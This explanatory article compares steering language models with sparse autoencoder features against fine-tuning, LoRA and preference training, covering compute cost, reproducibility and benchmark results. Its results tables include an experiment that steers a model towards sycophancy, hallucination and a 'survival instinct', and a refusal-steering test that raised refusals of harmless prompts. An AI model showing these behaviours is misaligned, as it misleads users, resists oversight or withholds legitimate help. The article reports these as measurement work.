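# Steering a language model with a sparse autoencoder or retraining it: cost and reproducibility

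## How steering with a sparse autoencoder works, and what it would replace

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. How it responds to an input depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. A developer who wants different behaviour can train the weights further or steer the model, which means leaving the weights unchanged and altering the model's calculations as it runs. One way to choose what to alter is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the model's internal state into a large set of separate directions, many of them associated with a recognisable topic or trait.

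Steering with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires training the SAE first, and a second training run may not produce the same directions. Once the SAE is trained, steering amounts to adding one list of numbers to another, which may be why it has a reputation for taking less compute than retraining and being easier to repeat.

### Activations and the residual stream

For every token it processes, a language model holds a list of numbers called the token's activation. Each of the model's layers in turn reads the current activation, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running total is the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the input layer to the output layer. A change to the stream at a middle layer therefore reaches every layer after it.

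The stream holds only 512 numbers per token in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models, but a model has to represent far more concepts than that. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations rather than to single entries, and that the model fits in more directions than entries by letting them overlap slightly. This works as long as only a few directions are in use at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the two Pythia models to recover such directions.

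### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes in an activation x and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and the number of features is the dictionary width. Feature i has an encoder row w_i, which detects it, and a decoder direction d_i, which writes it. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

z_i = σ(w_i · x + b_i)

Here b_i is a learned offset and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. In the simplest case σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its activity, plus a constant:

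x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small over a large body of text. It doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so a person or another language model has to label the features afterwards.

Accurate reconstruction alone would be of little use, because a wide dictionary can rebuild an activation by switching on thousands of features at once. Training must also limit the average number of features active on each token, called L0. One way is the L1 penalty used by Cunningham and colleagues, which adds λ(z_1 + … + z_m) to the loss; a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. However, training can lower this penalty without reducing the number of active features, by shrinking the z values and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues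 prevented this by fixing the length of the directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each feature's term in the penalty by the length of its direction.

An L1 penalty also reduces the activity of features that should be strongly active, which harms the reconstruction. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active features on each token, which sets L0 directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that, with 128 features active, a given reconstruction error did less damage to the model's predictions under TopK than under the other activation functions tried. But TopK gives a trivial token as many features as a difficult one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, and their SAE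 used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. JumpReLU SAEs give each feature its own learned threshold, below which its activity counts as zero, and penalise the number of active features. Reaching a particular L0 then takes trial and error with the penalty.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The widest had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The reconstruction could therefore miss up to 35% of the variance, and a steering method has to handle that remainder.

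### Two rules for steering

The simpler rule is addition. Pick a feature f, scale its decoder direction to length one, and add a multiple of it to the activation:

x' = x + s d_f

The number s is the steering strength, and a negative s pushes the model away from the concept. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies the rule at every position in the prompt, including formatting tokens, and at each token the model generates.

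The other rule is clamping, which fixes the feature's activity at a chosen value α whatever the text. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, e = x − x̂. They replaced z_f with α in the reconstruction, left the error unchanged, and passed the sum to the later layers, again at every token. When they clamped the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed activity, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The value α may be negative, although an encoder never produces negative activity. When they clamped a feature for errors in code to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output a faulty program would have given without the fault.

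Clamping sounds as if it needed the whole SAE. It does not, and a few lines of algebra show why. By the definition of the error, the original activation is exactly

x = z_1 d_1 + … + z_f d_f + … + z_m d_m + b_dec + e

and the clamped activation is

x' = z_1 d_1 + … + α d_f + … + z_m d_m + b_dec + e

Every term except one is the same in both lines. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

x' = x + (α − z_f) d_f

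Cunningham and colleagues had already written their edits in this form, changing several features at a time and taking the new values from the model's run on a slightly different sentence. The result holds however badly the SAE reconstructs the activation, because whatever the SAE misses is kept in e and added back unchanged. Once a feature is chosen, clamping needs only its encoder row (with the offset and any threshold) to read z_f and its decoder direction to write the change, while addition needs only the decoder direction. Bussmann and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 features for the open model Gemma 2 2B, and steering with one feature from a dictionary that size doesn't require loading the other 16,383.

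There are two exceptions. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a version of clamping in which the later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction and the error term is optional. Without the error term, the reconstruction doesn't cancel out, so the whole SAE has to run, and the model loses any information the SAE failed to capture. The second exception is TopK SAEs, where a feature is active only if it ranks among the k largest, so the other features have to be computed too. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *AxBench*, a benchmark of methods for controlling language models, that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs therefore need the entire encoder in memory.

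The ranking can usually be dropped after training. Bussmann and colleagues replace it with one fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest activations selected during training, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) makes a similar change to an SAE trained with plain TopK, so that each feature can be read independently.

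### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream held three numbers instead of a thousand, and the SAE had four features and a decoder constant of zero. On some token, the activation is x = (3, 1, 2). Feature 1 has the decoder direction (1, 0, 0) and activity 2.5. Feature 4, the one to be steered, has the decoder direction d = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Its encoder row happens to be the same, with an offset of −0.2, so its activity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 2. The other two features are inactive.

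The reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.5, 1.2, 1.6), and the error is (0.5, −0.2, 0.4). Clamping feature 4 to α = 5 turns the reconstruction into (2.5, 3, 4). Adding the error back gives (3, 2.8, 4.4).

The short formula skips the reconstruction and doesn't use feature 1. The feature being steered is at 2 and should be at 5, so the change is 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 1.8, 2.4). Adding this to (3, 1, 2) gives (3, 2.8, 4.4), as before.

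On this token, clamping to 5 and adding with strength 3 do the same thing. On other tokens they part ways:

| Activation x | Activity of feature 4 | After clamping to 5 | After adding with strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | 2 | (3, 2.8, 4.4) | (3, 2.8, 4.4) |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0 | (3, 3, 4) | (3, 1.8, 2.4) |
| (0, 3, 4) | 4.8 | (0, 3.12, 4.16) | (0, 4.8, 6.4) |

Clamping changes a token most where the concept is absent and very little where the concept is already strong. Addition makes the same size of change at every token, and on the last token it raises the feature's activity to 7.8.

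Wu and colleagues compared addition with clamping on two Gemma 2 models, using a score from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept, the relevance of the answer and its fluency. Addition averaged 0.165 and clamping 0.088, though clamping did noticeably better on the larger model than on the smaller. Both scores are low, and they come from one family of models and one collection of SAEs, so they do not show which rule works better on other models.

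The strength matters at least as much as the rule, but papers report it in different units, so a value copied from one paper to another SAE is meaningless without its unit. Templeton and colleagues give α as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activity, mostly between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated. Jørgensen and Hansen, who also clamp, try absolute values from 100 to 575. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports a push of 1,000 units against a feature's direction, in a model whose activations had an average length of 1,577 on the prompt.

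### What counts as retraining

Retraining means changing a model's behaviour by updating weights, and its forms vary widely in scale. The lightest in common use is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices, for each chosen weight matrix. The model adds the product of the pair to the frozen matrix. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 16,384 numbers to train, compared with 1,048,576 in the full matrix. Full fine-tuning updates every weight on examples of the wanted behaviour. In preference training, people or another model mark the better of two answers, and training makes answers of the better kind more likely. The largest form is a new pretraining run, which starts from random weights and goes through the whole body of training text again.

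Even neighbouring methods on this scale differ in the resources they need. Wu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for 500 concepts on both of their models, but limited resources meant they ran full fine-tuning for only 20 concepts, and only on the smaller model. The claim that steering is "cheaper than retraining" is therefore weak if retraining means a new pretraining run, which hardly anyone would undertake to change one trait, and much stronger if it means training a LoRA adapter.

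The line between steering and fine-tuning is not perfectly sharp either. Some methods use gradient descent, the procedure that trains weights, to learn a direction to add to the activations, while leaving the model's weights frozen. These methods count as steering under the definition above, although they need training data, as fine-tuning does. Steering also doesn't require an SAE. According to Wu and colleagues' short history, Subramani and colleagues proposed learned steering vectors for language models in 2022 as an alternative to expensive fine-tuning and unreliable prompts, and SAEs became a source of such vectors later.

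### Two kinds of cost and two kinds of repetition

Changing a model's behaviour takes work and computation once, during setup, and then more computation for every token. Setup for steering with an SAE includes collecting activations, training the SAE (which takes computation that grows with the dictionary width times the number of training steps), labelling its features, finding a suitable one and tuning the strength. Setup for retraining consists of obtaining the data and running the training, including any failed runs.

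Steering adds very little computation when the model runs. In Pythia-410M, clamping one feature takes 1,024 multiplications per token to read its activity and 1,024 to write the change, while the model itself performs some 400 million, roughly one per weight. The one-feature formula avoids running the complete encoder, which would take almost 17 million multiplications for a 16,384-feature SAE at that width. A fine-tuned model costs no more to run than the original, and a LoRA adapter adds no computation once its product has been merged into the weights. The difference in cost between steering and retraining therefore depends mainly on setup and on how many uses share it.

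One kind of repeatability is reuse, which means running a saved SAE or a saved model again. Templeton and colleagues label their bridge feature 34M/31164353, which identifies a training run and a position in its dictionary. Anyone with the saved SAE can look up the same direction next year and apply the same change, just as anyone with the saved weights of a fine-tuned model can load the same model. Both give the same results when reused, apart from the random choices in generating text and small numerical differences between machines.

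Re-derivation means training again from the start to try to get the same result. In a second SAE trained from a different seed (the number that fixes a training run's random choices), position 31,164,353 would not identify the same feature, and the SAE may contain no close match for it. A second fine-tuning run can also produce a model that behaves differently from the first. Comparing a saved SAE with a fresh fine-tuning run makes steering look more reproducible whatever the merits of the two methods, because it compares reuse with re-derivation. The dispute about reproducibility is mostly about re-derivation, which matters to anyone who has to rebuild a result because the file is private or the underlying model has changed.

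Does steering with an SAE still cost less than retraining when the cost of training the SAE is included, and if so, after how many uses? When both have to be redone from scratch, which method more reliably reproduces the same behaviour?

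## The case for steering instead of retraining

One of the fullest arguments for steering over fine-tuning is *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a November 2024 blog post by Goodfire. The company builds tools for inspecting and editing the insides of AI models, and it has a steering product to promote, which the post invites readers to try. According to the post, fine-tuning a model requires someone to put together a dataset, pay for the training, check what the model learned and repeat the process until it has learned the right thing. The model often picks up spurious correlations, or accidental patterns in the new data, and tracing them back to particular examples is extremely difficult. Changing a feature, by contrast, "is as easy as testing a new prompt", and Goodfire calls this "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning".

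Steering also gives finer control, according to the post. A developer can make answers slightly or much more concise by changing the steering strength. A business with ten kinds of customer could keep one model and adjust a few strengths for each kind. Features can also trigger one another. For example, a customer service agent could offer a bigger discount when the model detects that the customer is angry.

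Goodfire's post says that steering can do in minutes what would have taken months of fine-tuning, but it reports no trial against a fine-tuned model. Goodfire conceded that adding new knowledge calls for fine-tuning, because steering only draws on what the model already contains. By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated its SAE demo interface and the API through which developers used it. This shows that reuse depends on access to the saved SAE, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't control. Goodfire's notice gives no reason for the deprecation, so it isn't evidence that steering failed.

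Goodfire observed that its customers preferred moving quickly to newer models over putting resources into fine-tuning an old one. This is a reason to avoid fine-tuning, but it can also count against steering, because an SAE is fitted to the activations of a particular model, and a new model may need a new SAE before anyone can steer it this way.

### The cost of preparing a new behaviour

Steering should take less computation to set up than retraining. A model with P weights needs about 2P arithmetic operations to process one token and about 6P to train on one, because training also works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. A method that chooses features only by running the model over examples therefore needs about a third as much computation per token.

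*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) applies this to preference data, where each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. The method uses one SAE at an early-to-middle layer to detect which features the prompt activates, and a second at a late layer to steer. Before steering, it records which late-layer features are more common in rejected answers than in preferred ones, given the features of the prompt. For a new prompt, it looks up the 16 features most associated with rejection and turns each one down on the tokens where it is already active.

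Suppose a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer are each 1,000 tokens long. Preparing the steering method takes one pass over the prompt alone and one over the prompt with each answer. That is 5,000 tokens at 2P operations each, or 10,000P operations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of preference training and the main method compared with steering, trains on the prompt with each answer, which is 4,000 tokens at 6P. It also runs the same tokens through a frozen copy of the model at 2P, for a total of 32,000P. DPO therefore takes 3.2 times as much compute, which matches the estimate that Wedgwood and colleagues give.

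The measured gap was wider than the one estimated from operation counts. On Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, DPO took nearly 12 hours on four graphics processors, while preparing the steering method took about a fifteenth of that time on one. DPO therefore used roughly 60 times as many processor hours, though Wedgwood and colleagues caution that the two methods ran different code and used the hardware differently. They also timed RAHF-SCIT, a heavier two-stage fine-tuning method, on Gemma 2 9B. It took 8 hours 50 minutes and steering took 46 minutes, a ratio of about 11.5, compared with the 4.47 estimated from the operation count alone.

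None of these figures includes the cost of the SAEs. Wedgwood and colleagues started from public SAEs and trained them further on a large set of conversations, with separate SAEs for the two layers of each model. This extra training improved the score on Gemma 2 9B, where turning features down scored 3.48 with the retrained SAEs and 3.04 with the public ones on a cheaper version of the main test. On Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds tied on average.

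Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) needed even less preparation for *CorrSteer*. They ran Gemma 2 2B on up to 4,000 questions per task and measured how strongly each feature's activity correlated with a correct answer. They picked the best feature in each layer and set its steering strength to its average activity on correct answers. The whole pipeline, including loading the model and testing the result, took 555 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. They report no time for their fine-tuning baseline, so the time saved is unknown. The method also needs an SAE for every layer it steers, 25 in this case. They took theirs from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and did not count the computation needed to produce them.

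When the desired behaviour changes often, steering can share some of the preparation across behaviours. In an early experiment on steering a model towards a chosen topic, a shared step took 12.4 minutes, after which each topic took 62 seconds to prepare, compared with 333.6 seconds for fine-tuning. Steering therefore takes less total preparation time from the third topic onwards, again leaving out the training of the SAE. However, it added about 0.00092 seconds to each token generated, which would cancel the time saved on one topic after about 295,000 tokens. The time saved also matters little if the output barely changes, and steering had less effect than fine-tuning. On a measure of distance from medical text, the unchanged model averaged 1.30, the better steering setting 1.29 and the fine-tuned model 1.22.

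### Accuracy and side effects

Saving resources on preparation matters only if the steered model performs about as well as the retrained one. Cho and colleagues also argue that post-training changes every weight, has side effects that nobody can estimate in advance, and can unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour. To measure this damage, they calculated what share of the answers changed by each method went from right to wrong. They compared steering with fine-tuning, using the same examples for both, on three tests: MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options; and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems.

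| Test | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, steered | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Harmful share of changes, steered | Harmful share of changes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.4% | 30.9% | 35.3% | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 54.4% | 40.3% | 47.0% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The best result for steering is on MMLU. Steering changed 879 answers, improving 697 and making 182 worse, for a net gain of 515. Fine-tuning had nearly the same net gain, 508, but changed three times as many answers (2,724), improving 1,616 and making 1,108 worse. Someone who has already tested a model and wants to fix one weakness would have good reason to prefer the method that changes fewer answers.

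Steering did less well on the other two tests. Fine-tuning gained about five points on MMLU-Pro and steering about half a point, with similar shares of harmful changes. Both methods made the model worse on GSM8K. A more cautious version of steering, which keeps only the features that help on a separate set of questions, scored 53.1%, better than fine-tuning but slightly below the unchanged model. Cho and colleagues suggest that different steps of a calculation need different steering, which a fixed direction can't provide.

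Even the MMLU gain may come partly from formatting. Gemma 2 2B sometimes answers with something other than A, B, C or D. In one of the five runs, restricting the unchanged model to those four letters raised its score to 55.4%, compared with 56.3% for steering. That restriction needs neither an SAE nor any training. Cho and colleagues argue that the improvement isn't just formatting, because steering kept 89% of it after they removed every feature related to punctuation and layout. But the remaining features could also have made the model more likely to answer with a letter. The choice of features clearly matters, because random ones lowered accuracy to about 6%, or to near chance when the model had to choose one of the four letters.

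Cho and colleagues also steered the model to refuse harmful requests, but did not compare it with a fine-tuned model. Steering raised the refusal rate on HarmBench, a collection of such requests, from 46.6% to 73.8%, averaged over five runs. In a separate check at the normal strength, however, the model also refused 21.9% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 2.4% without steering. At twice that strength, the model stopped working properly and refused only 7.5% of the harmful requests. Steering left accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, at about 3.7%, which supports Goodfire's concession about knowledge.

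Preference alignment is a broader task than answering multiple-choice questions, and there the results depended on the model. Wedgwood and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which another language model marks open-ended answers out of ten. After preparation on the full preference dataset, the scores were:

| Model | Unchanged | Fixed SAE features | Prompt-dependent SAE features | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
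| Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 | 3.49 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 | 4.33 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.12 | 3.24 | 4.86 | 5.52 |

On the two Gemma models, steering matched DPO with a fraction of the computation. On Qwen3-8B it achieved about half of DPO's improvement. On AlpacaEval, another test of open-ended answers, steering beat DPO on both Gemma models but scored well below it on Qwen3-8B (17.8 against 24.6). However, the unchanged Gemma 2 9B scored 21.1, higher than it did with either method. Wedgwood and colleagues tried only a limited range of settings for DPO and say that more tuning might have improved it.

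The fixed-features column is a problem for the simplest argument for steering. Applying the same features to every prompt, which is closest to what Goodfire recommended, lowered all three models' MT-Bench scores. The version that competed with DPO has to read each prompt, look up the relevant features and check which are active at every token. It needs both SAEs while the model runs, so it loses the advantage of loading only one direction.

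### Learning from a few dozen examples

Fine-tuning often needs more examples than a developer has. An SAE may help because its features and their labels add information from outside the developer's small dataset.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 50 pairs of examples for each of five behaviours. They first computed a steering direction without an SAE, by taking the average difference between the model's activations on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that don't. With so few examples, that difference also includes accidental patterns in the dataset. They therefore used GPT-4o-mini to classify the SAE features in the direction as relevant or irrelevant, based on their labels, and subtracted the irrelevant ones. On average, GPT-4o-mini classified 104 features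 as irrelevant and fewer than eight as relevant. They then added about ten other features from the SAE whose labels were similar to those of the relevant ones.

Wang and colleagues compared the refined direction with a LoRA adapter trained on the same 50 pairs. The table shows how often each model displayed the wanted behaviour on 50 open-ended questions:

| Behaviour | Unchanged | LoRA | Difference direction | Refined with SAE |
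|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 2% | 10% | 20% | 34% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 88% | 94% | 86% | 98% |
| Hallucination | 2% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 24% | 38% | 34% | 44% |
| Survival instinct | 72% | 80% | 78% | 88% |
| Average | 37.6% | 46.4% | 45.6% | 56.4% |

SAE steering came first on all five and succeeded on 25 more of the 250 questions than LoRA. It also kept its advantage on sycophancy with 10 and with 1,000 training examples. With only 10, it did as well as the unrefined direction did with 1,000.

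The experiment favoured steering in two ways. First, the training examples were multiple-choice questions while the test questions were open-ended, and the fine-tuned model sometimes replied as though it were still choosing between options. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that steering generalises better, which is reasonable, but a developer who wanted open-ended answers would normally fine-tune on open-ended examples. Second, they tuned the steering strengths separately for each behaviour, while LoRA used settings chosen by dataset size. For corrigibility, they report results for 25 combinations of two of the strengths, and the 98% in the main comparison is the best of these. Only three combinations beat LoRA's 94%, and 18 did worse. Steering's lead on sycophancy is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but its two-question lead on corrigibility is very little evidence that it works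 better.

Wedgwood and colleagues provide a second test, using 250 preference examples instead of the full 61,000 or so. Steering beat DPO on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval for all three models. With the full dataset, steering had lost to DPO on MT-Bench for Qwen3-8B, but with 250 examples it scored 4.69 against DPO's 4.34. The heavier RAHF-SCIT method scored lower than steering on MT-Bench but higher on AlpacaEval for all three models, so the ranking depends partly on the test. Together, the two studies make a better case for steering when data is scarce than when it is plentiful.

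Wang and colleagues used a public SAE with about 65,000 features and did not count the cost of training it. Their method also depends on labels that someone had to produce.

### Training an adapter over the features

If fixed features are too crude, researchers can train a small network to select which features to change. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) does this for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its adapter takes the activation at one layer and sets how far to raise or lower each feature, leaving most unchanged. This still counts as steering because the model and the SAE stay frozen, but it requires the preference data, training run and search for good settings that steering was supposed to avoid.

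The adapter is not especially small either. It has a row of weights for every feature in the dictionary. The SAE for the 2B model has more than 56,000 features, and each row has 2,304 weights, one for each entry in the model's activations. That makes about 130 million trainable weights or more. A typical LoRA adapter for a model of that size has far fewer.

The adapter did well on its training objective. Ferrao and colleagues trained it with SimPO, another form of preference training, and compared it with full fine-tuning, which applied SimPO to all the model's weights. On the 2B model, the adapter reduced the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.58, and full fine-tuning reduced it to 2.19. On the 9B model, the adapter reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning, 2.46 against 2.74.

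After steering, the 9B model won 0.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, down from 34.7%. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.7% to zero, while the fully fine-tuned model scored 77.8%. The 2B model also lost most of its mathematical ability, but full fine-tuning damaged it just as badly. A model can evidently have a low preference loss and still perform very badly, so a comparison that reports only how well a method met its own objective may be misleading.

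Ferrao and colleagues present the adapter as a diagnostic tool rather than a competitor to full fine-tuning. Because it acts through labelled features, they could see how it had reduced the loss. In the 2B model, cancelling its changes to style and formatting features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12. Cancelling its changes to features for subjects such as honesty and safety raised the loss only to 2.63, so the adapter had mostly learned to adjust presentation. When they trained a new adapter for the 9B model without access to the style features, its win rate recovered to 5.6%, still far below that of the unchanged model. A fine-tuned model doesn't come with a list of what changed, so being able to inspect the changes is perhaps the clearest advantage of working through an SAE, though it has little to do with cost.

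They used public SAEs from Gemma Scope and left the cost of the SAEs out of the comparison, reasoning that an SAE can be reused in any number of studies once it has been trained and labelled.

### If the SAE is free

These comparisons leave out the cost of training the SAE, so they apply most directly to someone whose model already has good public SAEs. For that person, steering is a cheap first attempt at changing a behaviour the model can already produce, especially when there are few examples. The case for steering is weaker when the task requires difficult reasoning or new knowledge, or when there is plenty of training data. All the models tested had fewer than 10 billion weights, and Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs in their benchmark.

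However, the saving over fine-tuning comes from leaving the weights unchanged, not from the SAE, and steering directions that need no SAE also leave them unchanged. Wang and colleagues' plain difference direction averaged 45.6% without an SAE, close to LoRA's 46.4%. In Cho and colleagues' MMLU test, a direction of the same kind scored 55.1%, against 55.5% for SAE features. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested a direction calculated from the preference data without an SAE. On MT-Bench, it came within 0.07 points of their method on Gemma 2 2B, but trailed by 0.66 on Gemma 2 9B and 0.38 on Qwen3-8B.

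Compared with a plain steering direction, the SAE gives better results in some of these tests and a readable account of what was changed. Even a small improvement is worth having when the SAE is free, but if someone has to train it first, the improvement has to justify the expense.

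## The case for prompting, fine-tuning or simpler steering

Steering with an SAE saves nothing if it seldom produces the behaviour a developer wants, however little it costs to set up. Developers also have other cheap options that don't need an SAE, such as writing a better prompt, training a small adapter or computing a steering direction directly from the model's activations.

### AxBench

The main evidence for this view is AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. Each method has to make Gemma 2 2B or 9B work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions while still answering them properly. The concepts come from the public labels of SAE features, 500 for each layer tested, so every concept has a feature that is supposed to match it. This ought to favour SAEs.

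For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five more to test it. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), whether it followed the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The score for the answer is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so a model can't do well by talking only about the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same ratings in their reply to AxBench. When they steered a model towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The ratings were 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gave a score of 1.5. When they steered the model towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended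 the sights of Beijing and scored zero.

The table shows the average scores for six of the methods:

| Method | What it needs for each concept | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Training examples | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Training examples | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training examples | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
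| Difference direction | Examples with and without the concept | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | A labelled feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. LoReFT uses gradient descent to learn a small edit to the activations. Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning, although it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Their own method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction to add to the activations.

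Because the ratings are whole numbers, a single answer scores either zero or at least 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most one in six SAE-steered answers was acceptable on all three counts. By the same reasoning, at least 31% of the answers from LoRA and 45% of those from prompting were acceptable. The gap between SAEs and the leading methods is too wide to be explained by how the scores were averaged.

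Prompting tied with LoReFT on the smaller model and scored much higher on the larger one, presumably because the larger model is better at following instructions. Prompting requires no training, but the model must process the extra instruction with every request. ReFT-r1 does require training, but Wu and colleagues put its cost at about $0.008 per concept, or $4 for 500 concepts. The method scored more than three times as high as the SAE features.

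One weakness of the comparison is that it depends on the SAE labels being right. Language models generated the labels from text that activates each feature, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels may have lowered the SAE scores. A mislabelled feature could steer the model effectively towards something else and still score zero. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples, but this did no better overall on Gemma 2 9B, scoring 0.186 and 0.143 at the two layers tested, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for the original choice.

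### Choosing features by their effect

A feature that is good at detecting a concept may be bad at producing it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes much of the poor result to this. In one example, a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds to the word "primary". Steering moderately with it has no useful effect, and steering strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". A feature for hair in layer 22 works much better. At a suitable strength, the model writes a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

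Arad and colleagues devised an output score to find features of the second sort. They first pass the feature's decoder direction through the part of the model that turns activations into predictions, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. Then they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified. They take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

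P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. A high score means that the feature really does make the model produce the tokens associated with it. Scoring a feature takes about one run of the model and no examples of the concept.

They then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, with and without removing features whose output score was below 0.1:

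| Layer | SAE in AxBench | SAE, repeated without the filter | SAE, repeated with the filter | LoRA in AxBench | Prompting in AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.602 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.580 | 1.072 |

The filtered features scored close to LoRA but only about half as high as prompting. The filter was responsible for only part of their improvement over AxBench. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the gain appeared even when Arad and colleagues repeated the test without the filter. They suggest that that part of the gain came from different instructions or from unstable ratings by the language model acting as judge. At layer 20, the filter accounted for about 70% of the gain. Since they did not repeat the LoRA and prompting tests, it is unclear how those methods would have scored under the same conditions.

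The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed, while the LoRA and prompting averages cover every concept. Even a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features in a random sample from all layers. This is no problem for a researcher who wants some features that steer well, but a developer who needs one particular concept may find that its feature was removed and have to use another method.

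### Better labels and more tuning

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a method that replaced the labels using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which each feature was active. They looked for features active on most posts with a given tag and on few posts without it, adjusting for how common the tag was. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

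Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength more thoroughly than Wu and colleagues had. They tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, which makes 400 answers for every feature, and used repeated cross-validation so that they didn't score a strength on the same answers they had used to choose it. Wu and colleagues report choosing a separate strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features. But AxBench relied on only five answers to tune each feature, and many of them scored zero, so the choice of strength must have been noisy.

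On Gemma 2 9B, SAE steering scored close to AxBench's LoRA result for several of the forums, but prompting scored clearly higher. On the concept rating alone, steering scored almost as high as prompting, so most of the gap must come from answers that included the topic but were less fluent or less relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

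More tuning probably explains only a small part of the gain. When they tested 100 randomly chosen features with the public labels, the results were broadly in line with AxBench. Features chosen by their method also steered better than random ones when both kept their public labels, so the selection helped. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, which is surprising because Arad and colleagues found that what activates a feature is a poor guide to how well it steers. One possible explanation is that matching features to the topic of a whole post finds broader concepts than looking at the individual words that activate them.

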